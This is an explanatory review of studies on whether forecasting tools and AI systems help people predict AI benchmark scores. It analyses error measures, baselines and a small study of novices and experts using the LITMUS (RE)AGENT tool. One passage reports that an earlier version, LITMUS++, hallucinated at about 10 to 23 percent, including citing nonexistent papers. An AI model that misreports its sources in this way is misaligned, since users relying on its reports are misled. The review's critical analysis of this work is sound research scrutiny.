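# Do forecasting tools help experts and novices predict how well AI models will perform, and how should this be tested?

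## What is a score forecast, and what is being compared?

AI developers and researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. A score forecast is a numeric prediction, usually from 0 to 100, of a model's result on a test whose outcome the forecaster does not know. People make such forecasts informally whenever they choose a model for work on which they have seen no results. Researchers have also built software that searches published papers, analyses their results and proposes a number. Whether this software makes people's forecasts more accurate depends a good deal on the comparison chosen.

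*LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,500 questions about how models perform across languages, and a tool to answer them. One question is how well DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes code from instructions in Nepali. The recorded score is 1.5. A forecast of 55 would have looked sensible to someone who hadn't seen that result, but it would have been wrong by more than 50 points. The forecaster might have started from Bangla, a related language. In *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 2* (2025), an entry to a contest on turning Bangla instructions into Python programs, six models scored between 20 and 74, and translating the instructions into English first raised the best score to 81. On a different task in Nepali, judging the sentiment of tweets, three commercial language models in *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) all scored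 between 88 and 90 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

The figure of 1.5 is a pass@1 score, the percentage of tasks on which the model's first program passes every hidden test. It equals three tasks in 200. One large benchmark of this kind, *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024), has 22,080 prompts, 80 for each pairing of 23 natural languages with 12 programming languages, and about eight automatic test cases per prompt.

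A score depends on the model, the test and the set-up. *Arkios* (2026) presents a small English-Nepali model that scored 24.0, no better than chance, on a Nepali reading test when it had to answer with a letter from A to D. It scored 30.6 on the same test when the marking used the text of the answers. The letter format also produced a chance-level score in English, so the problem was the format. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that scores can move by 1 to 3 points between runs even with identical prompts, and that changing the testing software can shift them by more than 5. A forecasting question that doesn't specify the set-up therefore has no single right answer, and some apparent forecasting error will be noise in the "true" score. Mittal and colleagues took their answers from published papers and list measurement noise among the limits of their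 benchmark, so an answer as odd as 1.5 may partly reflect noise.

People forecast benchmark scores mostly because running the tests takes money and time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Filling the gaps can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Stanford AIMS Lab justifies *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest in predicting which questions an AI system will answer correctly, by pointing to enterprises, hospitals and schools that have to choose AI systems with few resources for testing them. Better forecasts can also improve the choice itself. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) studied 19 open-source models on 12 datasets and found that picking the model forecast to be most accurate in the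 next period identified the eventual best performer more often than picking the model with the best average across all past periods.

Forecasts can also help people decide which tests to build. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) describes a designer who could build a benchmark from either the quick word puzzles that radio callers solve on air or the hard ones that listeners take home for a week. Using only written descriptions, a language model predicted that GPT-4o would score 68 on the on-air puzzles and 14 on the take-home ones. The actual scores were 65 and 6. The second forecast was more than double the actual score, but the designer could still have learned from the two forecasts that the take-home puzzles leave models more room to improve.

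### Looking up, inferring and forecasting

People use "predicting a score" for three different tasks. The first is finding a published score and reading it correctly. The second is inferring a missing score from related results. For example, someone might infer a model's Nepali score from its Bangla score or from other models' Nepali scores. The third is forecasting the score of a future model, for which nobody has any results yet.

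Whether a forecaster can look up a score or has to infer it depends on which papers they can read. The Nepali score is in a paper, so anyone with a search engine may find it. Mittal and colleagues turned the question into an inference by withholding some papers from the systems they tested. Their questions fall into five grades, according to how closely the available evidence matches the question. The available papers cover both the language and the model family in the first grade, and neither in the last. In the three between, the forecaster must extrapolate from other models, from a similar language or from a distant one. Even the first grade is not pure lookup, because "same model" there means the same family and not the exact version.

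Missing scores can be inferred more accurately when more related scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos treat the scores as a table with most cells empty and fill it in using two underlying factors per model, roughly its general ability and its leaning towards some kinds of task. They tested the method on 27 models, predicting each model's scores using only older models' scores and a few of its own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

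Confusing these tasks makes a tool look better than it is. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked language models to estimate the accuracy of named AI systems, and checked how often the estimates put two systems in the right order. GPT-4.1 ordered 21 percentage points more pairs correctly than the rule "the newer system is better" for systems released before the end of GPT-4.1's training data. For later systems, it did 4 points worse than the rule. The much more recent Claude Opus 5.5 beat the rule by only 2 points on benchmarks released after its training data ended, a margin that chance could explain. Some of GPT-4.1's success with older systems was probably recall, although Shan and colleagues also found that newer systems are harder to order by any method. Accuracy on old models is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will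 forecast future ones.

### What an error of 15 points means

The usual measure of accuracy for score forecasts is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between forecast and true value, in points. Lower is better. For *n* forecasts *f* and true scores *t*:

MAE = (|*f*₁ − *t*₁| + |*f*₂ − *t*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ − *t*ₙ|) / *n*

Suppose a model's true scores on three tests are 20, 50 and 80. Two people forecast each score, while a simple rule always forecasts 50, the average of the three true scores.

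| | True score | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Always guess the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Test 2 | 50 | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Test 3 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| MAE | | 15 | 25 | 20 |

Forecaster A misses by 15, 10 and 20 points, giving an MAE of 15, a quarter lower than the rule's. Forecaster B does worse than the rule. Suppose the true scores were instead 60, 66 and 72. Guessing the average, 66, would give errors of 6, 0 and 6, and an MAE of 4. Forecaster A's MAE of 15, which beat the rule on the original scores, would be almost four times the rule's MAE on these.

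The same MAE can be good on one set of questions and poor on another. Park and colleagues gathered 1,523 results from 2025 papers. Guessing the average gave an MAE of 23.0 on these, so GPT-5's MAE of 14.8, which it reached from descriptions, was a real improvement. On the machine-translation questions of Mittal and colleagues, six AI systems all had MAEs between 6.2 and 10.0, so an MAE of 15 would have come last.

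The rule in these examples has an unfair advantage because it uses the average of the true scores, which no forecaster has. Park and colleagues call theirs an "oracle" for that reason. A fairer version uses only scores already on record. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos guessed each missing score from the average of other models on the same benchmark, the median error was about 10 points, compared with 4.6 for their own method. The average is also not always the best constant to guess. If the true scores are 0, 0 and 90, guessing the average of 30 every time gives an MAE of 40, while guessing 0 gives 30. This matters for tasks like coding in Nepali, where many scores may be close to the lowest possible score.

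Other simple rules can be much harder to beat. Thomas and colleagues found that repeating the latest yearly score cut the MAE by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) covers forecasts of how a score will change later in a training run, where the simple rule is to predict no change. No forecaster, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, improved on this rule across the sources of data. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run, instead of only the curve of past scores, raised its error by 27%. A tool that mainly fetches more evidence may therefore not improve forecasts.

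### Five conditions

A study of forecasting tools can compare five conditions. The errors in the last column are invented, to show how the comparisons come apart.

| Condition | Where the forecast comes from | Invented MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | A person with the question text and their own knowledge, without search, chatbot or analysis tool | 20 |
| General tools | A person with ordinary web search and chatbots | 16 |
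| Specialised tool | A person with a system that retrieves evidence, analyses it and proposes a score forecast | 14 |
| Tool alone | The specialised tool's own forecast, with no person adjusting it | 12 |
| Simple rule | A formula, such as always guessing the average | 18 |

People using the specialised tool have an error 6 points lower than people with no aid. An ordinary chatbot and a search engine already lower the error by 4 points, so the specialised tool accounts for only 2. A buyer who already pays for a chatbot should judge the tool by that 2-point improvement.

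The tool improves people's forecasts by 6 points here, but their adjustments still leave those forecasts 2 points worse on average than the tool's own. An organisation that wanted only accurate numbers would therefore use the tool's forecast unchanged. Unaided people do 2 points worse than the simple rule, so a third of the 6-point gain from using the tool only brings them level with a formula that is free to use.

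None of these answers can replace another, and a study can provide only those for which it ran both conditions. For example, Mittal and colleagues compared their tool with general chatbots in a test with eight people, but did not include an unaided condition.

### Novices, experts and superforecasters

The answer may also depend on how much experience a person has with the subject. Researchers draw the line between novices and experts in different places, so two studies of "experts" may have tested quite different people. Mittal and colleagues counted undergraduates with less than a year's experience of evaluating language software as novices. Their experts ranged from researchers with one to three years in the field to a faculty member with more than five.

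A superforecaster is a person selected for a record of accurate forecasts, who need not know the subject. The Pro forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus are a similar group. *FutureEval* (2026), Metaculus' overview of its forecasting contest, describes them as "hand-picked". In the contest's *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten Pros answered 99 questions from a set that ranged from Tesla's car deliveries to whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing, and nobody specializes in all of those subjects. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "expert forecasters" for a group it contrasts with the general crowd. An expert forecaster in this sense may still be a novice in machine learning.

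Knowing a subject and forecasting well are different skills. An expert on Nepali language software might know that some models' tokenizers, the components that cut text into pieces, delete vowel signs from the script. That suggests such a model will do badly, but not how badly. When Baral and colleagues restored the missing signs, one model's score rose by 8.4 points, while another's, which had learned from text without the signs, fell by 9.5. A good forecaster who had never heard of a tokenizer would start from what similar models usually score and adjust only as far as the evidence justified, and could predict the score more accurately than the expert.

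Limited direct evidence suggests that subject knowledge alone helps only a little with forecasting scores. Park and colleagues asked seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning to forecast scores unaided. Their mean absolute error (MAE) was 19.6, against 21.7 for guessing the average. This was only a pilot, with 140 forecasts, and the guessing rule had the advantage of using the true average. Still, the students' lead of about 2 points suggests that experts could also benefit from a tool, though perhaps not in the same way as novices. A novice may need the relevant papers, while an expert may benefit more from a reminder of what models usually score.

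## What did the study of four novices and four experts find?

Mittal and colleagues have come closest to directly testing whether a specialised tool helps novices and experts forecast scores. Four novices and four experts forecast how well language models would write code from instructions in various languages, first with ordinary chatbots and then with LITMUS (RE)AGENT, which the researchers built. Both groups rated their forecasts as better justified with the tool, and novices took more than twice as long over each one. The researchers do not report how far the forecasts were from the true scores.

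### How the tool makes a forecast

LITMUS (RE)AGENT is a group of AI agents, which are language models that can use other software, such as a search engine, on their own. In the main tests, they all ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. If a user asked how well DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would write code from instructions in Shona, a Bantu language spoken in Zimbabwe, the system would go through five steps.

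1. One agent splits the question into hypotheses that could each lead to a forecast. For Shona, one might be that the model will do about as well as it does in Zulu, a related language. Another might be that its score depends on how much Shona text exists online.
2. A small team of agents takes up each hypothesis and looks for papers with relevant scores. The team also consults a collection of notes on how to reason about missing results, including common assumptions and typical mistakes.
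3. A coding agent describes each language as a list of numbers. It often uses lang2vec, a software library that covers grammar, language families and geography.
4. The coding agent then fits a regression, a statistical model that relates those numbers to known scores, and uses it to estimate the missing score.
5. The last agent combines the teams' results into a forecast and a report that cites the papers behind it, sometimes with a range of uncertainty.

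The teams work in parallel, and a supervising agent stops any team whose hypothesis turns out to be irrelevant or redundant. Mittal and colleagues call this arrangement a directed acyclic graph, which means a step can depend on earlier steps but never loop back to them.

The regression is the least reliable part. The agents' code ran in only 30.6% of conversations, or 54.6% when retries were allowed, so many forecasts must have relied on retrieved scores and GPT-4.1's reasoning without a working regression. The search was better, with 83.5% of queries judged relevant to the hypothesis, though the judge was a language model.

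In *LITMUS++*, Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version with the same branching structure. It was meant to automate the choice of relevant features for each language, which an older predictor had left to experts. They tested it on 300 questions, half of which asked for a number, and did not ask any people to make forecasts. The MAE was close to 12 or lower except where the evidence came from a distant language. LITMUS (RE)AGENT adds more notes, gives the coding agent the library of language features, and uses revised prompts.

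### How accurate the tool is without people

Some of the 1,500 questions in the newer benchmark ask for a score, and others ask for a comparison, such as which model does best in Italian. MAE applies only to the questions that ask for a score. On those, the tool's MAE was 10.4, compared with 16.5 for GPT-4.1 when it received the available evidence in a single prompt and answered immediately. Mittal and colleagues also tested a single GPT-4.1 agent that could search, run code and read the notes, but could not divide the work among teams.

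| Task | LITMUS (RE)AGENT | Single agent | GPT-4.1, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 14.2 | 17.8 | 39.8 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 20.0 | 29.6 | 18.2 |
| Questions about texts and images | 9.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Classification and inference | 7.9 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| Summarisation | 6.5 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Translation | 6.2 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| All numeric questions | 10.4 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

Most of the tool's lead over plain GPT-4.1 comes from code generation, where the gap is 25.6 points. On the other five tasks the gap is at most about 3 points, and GPT-4.1 did better in mathematics. The simple averages over those five tasks are 10.0 for the tool and 11.1 for GPT-4.1. The tool would have added little for someone forecasting translation or classification scores, and the human study used only code generation.

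Code scores are easy to mispredict because one model can do very well in some languages and fail completely in others. *mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2024) tested six models on the same 164 programming problems in 204 languages. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 93.3% of them when the instructions were in Chinese and none when they were in Assamese. This spread may partly explain why GPT-4.1 did so badly with one prompt, although its MAE on code was still 28.4 when the papers it received covered both the language and the model family.

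Even on code, the size of the tool's lead depends on what it is compared with. The single agent's MAE was 17.8, which is 22 points below GPT-4.1's, while the full tool's was 25.6 points below. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, that agent had the specialised notes. Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents from Microsoft, had neither the notes nor the language features, but its MAE of 27.0 was still far below GPT-4.1's. A person who questions a chatbot repeatedly and checks its answers against papers is probably more like these agents than like GPT-4.1 with one prompt, so the 25.6-point gap likely overstates what the tool could add for the people in the human study.

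The branching structure alone does not explain the tool's accuracy on code either, because LITMUS++ has the same structure and its MAE on these questions was 21.1, worse than the single agent's. Across all tasks, LITMUS (RE)AGENT was right on 21.6% of the comparison questions, and the single agent was right on 20.1%.

A few large misses account for much of the tool's average error. Mittal and colleagues found that the median error was often low where the mean was high, particularly for code and mathematics when evidence was scarce. On code questions, the tool's mean absolute error was 7.9 when the papers covered both the language and the model family, but 20.4 when they covered neither. Someone using the tool would therefore gain most from recognising the occasional forecast that is badly wrong. A human study could test whether novices or experts can do that.

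### What the participants did

Mittal and colleagues recruited the eight participants by direct invitation and did not pay them. The novices were studying computer science or AI and had never worked with multilingual benchmarks. All ten questions were about code generation, which the write-up lists as the specialty of only one expert.

For each question, participants had to give a named model's pass@1 score in a named language. They answered five questions with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the baseline phase, then five different questions with the specialised tool in the assisted phase. Everyone worked from the same restricted set of papers. Everyone also used the chatbots first, so practice could have changed the results, as could differences between the two sets of questions.

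After each question, participants filled in a form with their forecast and, optionally, an 80% interval, a range they expected to contain the true score 80% of the time. They also listed the methods they had used and the difficulties they had met, and rated their forecast on several scales.

The written definitions of the rating scales affect how to read the results. For confidence, 3 out of 5 meant that the participant had found relevant patterns but no directly reported score, and 5 meant that the participant had found an exact or nearly exact match in the papers. The confidence ratings are therefore closer to ratings of the evidence than to probabilities of being right. For justification, 1 meant a number with no explanation, and 5 meant a thorough explanation backed by evidence. The actionability scale ran from too uncertain for any decision to good enough for deciding whether to deploy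 a model.

All eight people finished the baseline phase, but two experts ran short of time in the assisted phase and each answered fewer than five questions. The percentages in the write-up fit 40 answers with the chatbots and 35 with the tool. If those counts are right, the experts gave 15 answers with the tool instead of 20.

It is also unclear which version of the tool participants used. The main text refers to LITMUS (RE)AGENT, but the list of questions and parts of the survey refer to LITMUS++, the older version. This may be only a leftover label. If participants did use LITMUS++, the tool's own MAE on code questions was about 7 points higher than that of LITMUS (RE)AGENT.

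### What the participants reported

Every average rating of the forecasts themselves rose in the assisted phase, for both groups.

| | Novices, chatbots | Novices, tool | Experts, chatbots | Experts, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (0–5) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Justification (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Actionability (1–5) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Clarity of the steps (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
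| Ability to explain the forecast (1–5) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Usefulness of the software (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Effort saved (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Minutes per question | 5.9 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Novices gained about a point in both confidence and actionability. The experts' largest gain was in justification, yet they rated the specialised tool as no more useful than the chatbots and thought it saved slightly less effort. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experts valued the tool's record of its reasoning more than any effort it saved. The ratings fit that interpretation, but a sample of four experts is weak evidence for it.

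Novices also spent far longer with the tool, averaging nearly 70 minutes for five questions compared with about 30 minutes with chatbots. They may have spent some of the extra time waiting, since four participants complained that the tool was slow, and some of it thinking, which could have raised the ratings whatever software they used. The experts' gain in justification is harder to explain this way because their average time per question barely changed. But that average leaves out the questions that two experts had no time to answer, so it may understate how long the tool takes.

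Participants relied more on the software's answer when they used the specialised tool. They listed tool output among their methods for 35% of answers in the baseline phase (14 of 40) and 66% in the assisted phase (23 of 35). With the chatbots, the most common method had been interpolation (estimating a score from known scores on either side of it), which participants listed 18 times. Guessing fell from four answers to one. Greater reliance on the tool should improve accuracy if its forecasts are better than people's own, but it would reduce accuracy on questions where the tool is badly wrong, unless people notice.

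Missing data was the most common difficulty both with and without the tool. About 77% of answers mentioned it in each phase (31 answers in the unassisted phase and 27 in the assisted phase). Complaints about having too many papers fell from 10 to 5. The tool seems to have helped people get through the papers they had, but it did not make missing scores less of a problem.

Participants' answers to the survey at the end of each phase changed less than their ratings of individual forecasts. They found the phases equally demanding mentally, rating each 3.4 on average. Their rating of their own success went from 2.8 to 2.7, even though their confidence in individual forecasts had risen. They gave the tool 4.3 out of 5 for transparency and 3.7 for trust. One expert said the tool sometimes disagreed with other tools, so they had to go back to the papers to check.

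In the final survey, seven people said whether the tool had made their forecasts more accurate. Three said it clearly had, two said slightly, and two saw no difference. This is the study's most direct evidence on accuracy, but it is weak. The write-up does not mention that participants ever learned the true scores, and without those scores they could judge only how good their forecasts seemed. They also knew which software was being tested, and people who volunteer at a developer's invitation may be inclined to rate its tool favorably.

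Participants gave less favourable answers to a similar question after each forecast, which asked them to compare it with what they thought they could have done unaided. They rated the forecast as better in 24 of 40 answers (60%) with chatbots and 23 of 35 (65.7%) with the tool. The share of "much better" answers was higher with the tool, at 22.9% compared with 15%. But the share in the two "worse" categories was also higher, at 22.9% (eight answers) compared with 17.5% (seven), while "same" fell from 22.5% with chatbots to 11.4% with the tool. There were too few "worse" answers to show that the tool made forecasts worse, but participants saw only a small overall advantage when they judged one forecast at a time.

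### Why better justification is not better accuracy

A forecast can have good reasons behind it and still be far off. Raihan and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 64.4 with instructions in Xhosa, 26.7 in Zulu and 4.8 in Shona. All three are Bantu languages, so someone who knew only the Xhosa and Zulu scores could reasonably average them and forecast about 46 for Shona, with a clear explanation and a paper to cite.

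The tool's output is also well suited to raising a justification rating, because it gives the user a written argument with sources, which is most of what the top of that scale describes. The argument would earn the same rating even if its prediction were wrong. The sources can be wrong as well. When Mittal and colleagues tested LITMUS++ in 2025, its hallucination rate, which included citing papers that do not exist, was about 23% when the evidence was most plentiful and about 10% when it was scarcest.

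An AI judge's ratings in the main benchmark show that a forecast's plausibility can differ greatly from its accuracy. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored each system's reports on code generation from 1 to 5 for how plausible their forecasts were.

| System | Plausibility rating | MAE on code generation |
|---|---|---|
| LITMUS (RE)AGENT | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1, one prompt | 4.4 | 39.8 |
| Magentic-One | 3.8 | 27.0 |
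| LITMUS++ | 3.1 | 21.1 |

The most accurate system was rated the most plausible, but among the other three, the less accurate systems were rated more plausible. GPT-4.1's own one-prompt reports came second for plausibility, with an error almost three times the tool's. An AI judge may favour reports from its own model, and people might judge better. In 2025, however, Mittal and colleagues asked two human annotators to check an AI judge's ratings of several qualities, including plausibility, and each annotator agreed with about four in five of the ratings. The annotators could see the judge's reasoning, which may have swayed them, so this is only weak evidence that the same reports would mislead people.

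Participants' greater confidence with the tool is a problem if their accuracy did not also improve. One question asked how surprised they would be if their forecast were wrong by 5 points. The share of "very" answers rose from 7.5% with chatbots to 25.7% with the tool, while "not at all" fell from 25% to 8.6%. Mittal and colleagues count this as an improvement in "calibration confidence", but calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right, and these answers measure only the confidence.

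The tool's record suggests that some of that confidence was misplaced. Its average error on code questions was 14.2 points, and 7.9 points even with the closest evidence. Typical errors may have been smaller, because a few large misses raise those averages. But someone who accepts the tool's forecasts can expect to be off by more than 5 points fairly often, and a quarter of the answers in the assisted phase came from people who would have been very surprised by an error that large.

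The 80% intervals could have shown whether participants were overconfident. If their confidence was justified, coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true score, should be about 80%. The study's write-up omits both coverage and the number of people who filled in the optional interval. In 2025, Mittal and colleagues described the uncertainty estimates of LITMUS++ as calibrated, but did not report coverage either.

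### The errors nobody has reported

No participants forecast without software, so the study's only evidence on whether either kind helps is participants' own guesses. The write-up also leaves out the tool's own forecasts for the ten questions, so readers can't tell whether people improved on them.

The participants' errors should be easy to calculate, because Raihan and colleagues had already published scores for eight of the ten combinations of model and language. The study's true scores probably came from their paper. Its score for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in Nepali is the same 1.5 that Mittal and colleagues recorded, and both papers use the unusual model name "Claude-3.5-Opus".

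| Phase | Model | Language | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | GPT-4 | Hindi | none |
| Chatbots | GPT-4o | Odia | 71.4 |
| Chatbots | GPT-3.5 | Romanian | 50.7 |
| Chatbots | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Shona | 4.8 |
| Chatbots | Claude-3.5-Opus | Bosnian | 82.6 |
| Tool | CodeT5+-2B | Malay | none |
| Tool | Claude-3.5-Opus | Macedonian | 73.9 |
| Tool | GPT-4o | Bengali | 79.2 |
| Tool | GPT-3.5 | Dari | 28.3 |
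| Tool | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Swahili | 36.3 |

Anyone with these scores and the participants' forecasts could calculate an MAE for each group and phase in minutes, but a lower MAE in the assisted phase would not necessarily show that the tool helped. Someone who answered 50 to every question would have an MAE of 25.0 on the four scored questions in the baseline phase and 22.1 on the four in the assisted phase, an improvement of almost 3 points without any tool. The very low score for Shona accounts for much of the error in the baseline phase, and eight participants are too few to even out such differences.

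Even so, the errors would be better evidence on accuracy than anything in the current write-up. For now, the study indicates that these eight people, taken together, found their forecasts better justified with the tool than with chatbots, and felt more confident in them. It does not show that either group's forecasts were more accurate with the tool.

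## How accurate are researchers without a tool, and AI systems without people?

Three studies have given people and AI systems the same questions about AI research. Park and colleagues asked for predictions of scores, and GPT-5's were closer than those of seven researchers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two methods would work better, and an AI system trained for the task was right more often than groups of researchers. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found instead that people answered questions about 100 AI-related events better than GPT-4o did.

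| Study | Question | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | What will the model score? | MAE 19.6 | GPT-5: MAE 13.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two methods will win? | 48.9% right | Trained GPT-4.1 with retrieval: 64.4% right |
| Wu and colleagues | Will this result happen by a given month? | 73.0% right | GPT-4o: 52.5% right |
| Wu and colleagues | Which of four approaches will achieve it? | 67.0% right | GPT-4o: 40.0% right |

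### Forecasting scores from a description

Park and colleagues took results from published papers and described each test without its name or any results. Each description covered the task, the source of the data, the marking rule, how the model was prompted and any signs of difficulty. The model tested was always GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Each researcher read 20 descriptions and, for each, forecast the model's accuracy as a whole number from 1 to 100 and gave a short reason. They had two to three minutes per description and could not search for anything. GPT-5 forecast the same 140 results from the same text.

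If the prediction errors roughly followed a bell curve, chance could move the researchers' MAE of 19.6 by about 2.5 points either way, and GPT-5's 13.6 by a little less. Chance could therefore explain the researchers' 2-point lead over the average, but probably not GPT-5's 6-point lead over the researchers. Seven people are still too few to represent researchers in general.

The study also gives a hint about what the researchers got wrong. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.40 with the true scores, where 1 means that forecasts and scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. GPT-5's correlation was 0.69. On the same bell-curve assumption, forecasts with a correlation of *r*, rescaled as well as possible, have this error:

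best MAE ≈ √(1 − *r*²) × MAE of guessing the average

Guessing the average gave an MAE of 21.7, so for *r* = 0.40 the formula gives 19.9, almost exactly the researchers' actual error. This suggests they probably lost little accuracy by guessing too high or too low overall. They had trouble telling hard tests from easy ones, and a tool would have to help with that. The formula is only a rough guide, since it gives 15.7 for GPT-5, about 2 points more than its actual error.

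In the February 2026 version of the paper, Park and colleagues call these people "expert forecasters" and describe them as six graduate students and a professor. In a later version, they describe seven PhD students and call the study a pilot and its result exploratory. The later wording is more accurate, since nobody had chosen these people for their forecasting skill, and Park and colleagues accept that training might improve that skill.

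GPT-5 did about as well on the much larger set of 2025 results, with an MAE of 14.6 in the February version and 14.8 in the later one. Its error varied little by subject, from 12.0 on multilingual tests to 15.8 on safety tests. Other AI systems did much worse. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an MAE of 19.6 on the 2025 results, and several other methods improved less, with errors close to that of guessing the average. Compared with guessing the average, the researchers reduced the error by about 10% on their questions, Qwen3-32B by 15% on the larger set, and GPT-5 by more than a third on both. This is evidence that one strong model, released in August 2025, beat a few researchers working quickly.

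GPT-5's stated confidence also partly indicated which of its forecasts were more reliable. Its MAE fell to 9.9 on the accuracy forecasts in which it expressed the most confidence. The researchers did not state their confidence, so it is unknown whether theirs would have been informative too.

### How much does finding papers help?

Park and colleagues also let the models search for papers, with a tool that blocked those containing the answers. GPT-5's MAE fell from 14.7 to 14.0, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 searched about three times per question and Qwen3-32B less than once. Another language model rated most of the papers the two models found as only moderately relevant. Park and colleagues conclude that most of GPT-5's accuracy came from its reasoning and from information learned in training.

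The 0.7-point gain from retrieval is small compared with GPT-5's 6-point lead over the researchers. Retrieval might help people more, because GPT-5 had already learned from a large body of papers in training, while a novice may have read almost none of them.

Evidence can also help AI systems a great deal when it closely matches the question. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict how much a proposed change, such as a new optimizer or a different mix of training data, would improve an AI system. It predicted first without any past results, then with records of earlier experiments on the same system. They also fitted ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records.

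| Gain to predict | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Ridge regression with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score, in points | 1.58 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Coding score, in points | 5.98 | 4.17 | 5.02 |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 13.19 | 1.34 | 12.73 |

These are average errors in predicting a change, which is usually much smaller than a score, so they can't be compared with GPT-5's 13.6, but they can be compared within each row. Without records, Opus 5 did worse than the simple method on all three, and with records it did better.

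Wang and colleagues then tested how well 13 language models ranked the proposed changes to one of the systems. The rank correlations ran from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best model without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

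The two sets of results are compatible. Moderately relevant papers added little to the information GPT-5 already had, while records from the system in question added a lot to what Opus 5 had. Similarly, Mittal and colleagues' tool had far lower error on code questions when the available papers covered both the language and the model family. A specialised tool is therefore likely to help most when there is close evidence that the user would not have found. Without such evidence, the tool adds less to the language model inside it.

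### Choosing the better of two methods

Wen and colleagues instead asked forecasters to read summaries of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on most of them. Each pair had at least three benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues left out ties.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language AI. The researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and about two thirds had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. For the AI system, Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with an agent that finds and summarises papers.

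There were only 45 pairs, so the percentages are easier to judge as counts.

| Forecaster | Right, of 45 | Share | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% | 34–63% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 46–74% |
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% | 50–78% |

The majority did about as well as chance. The AI system got seven more pairs right, which Wen and colleagues describe as a large margin, but the ranges overlap considerably. Because everyone judged the same pairs, a paired test would be more precise than comparing the ranges. But the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the system missed no more than one of the 22 pairs the majority got right. It would have missed about eight of them if its successes were unrelated to the majority's.

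The 60.0% for the best researchers overstates their accuracy. Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic after seeing the results, then reported that person's accuracy on the same pairs. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of the five would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69%. A best score of 60% is therefore not evidence of skill. To find out whether some researchers really are better at this, one would have to pick them on one set of pairs and test them on another.

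The researchers' agreement with each other is equally weak evidence. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people answering by coin toss would match their majority 69% of the time.

The scoring was stricter for the AI system than for the people. Wen and colleagues gave the system each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked it wrong if it changed its answer. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so the 64.4% may understate how often the system would be right if asked once. The rule also affects the claim that ordinary models do no better than chance, because GPT-4.1's score of about 52% without the extra training may be better than chance under it.

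Most of the system's advantage came from training on past outcomes. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, this training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Retrieving related papers also helped, but only when the model received summaries of the whole papers. On 600 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieval, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with the summaries. On pairs involving unpublished ideas, the trained system was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. This is lower than its 77% on published ideas, but with only 33 pairs, the margin of error is about 16 points either way.

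### Why people beat GPT-4o

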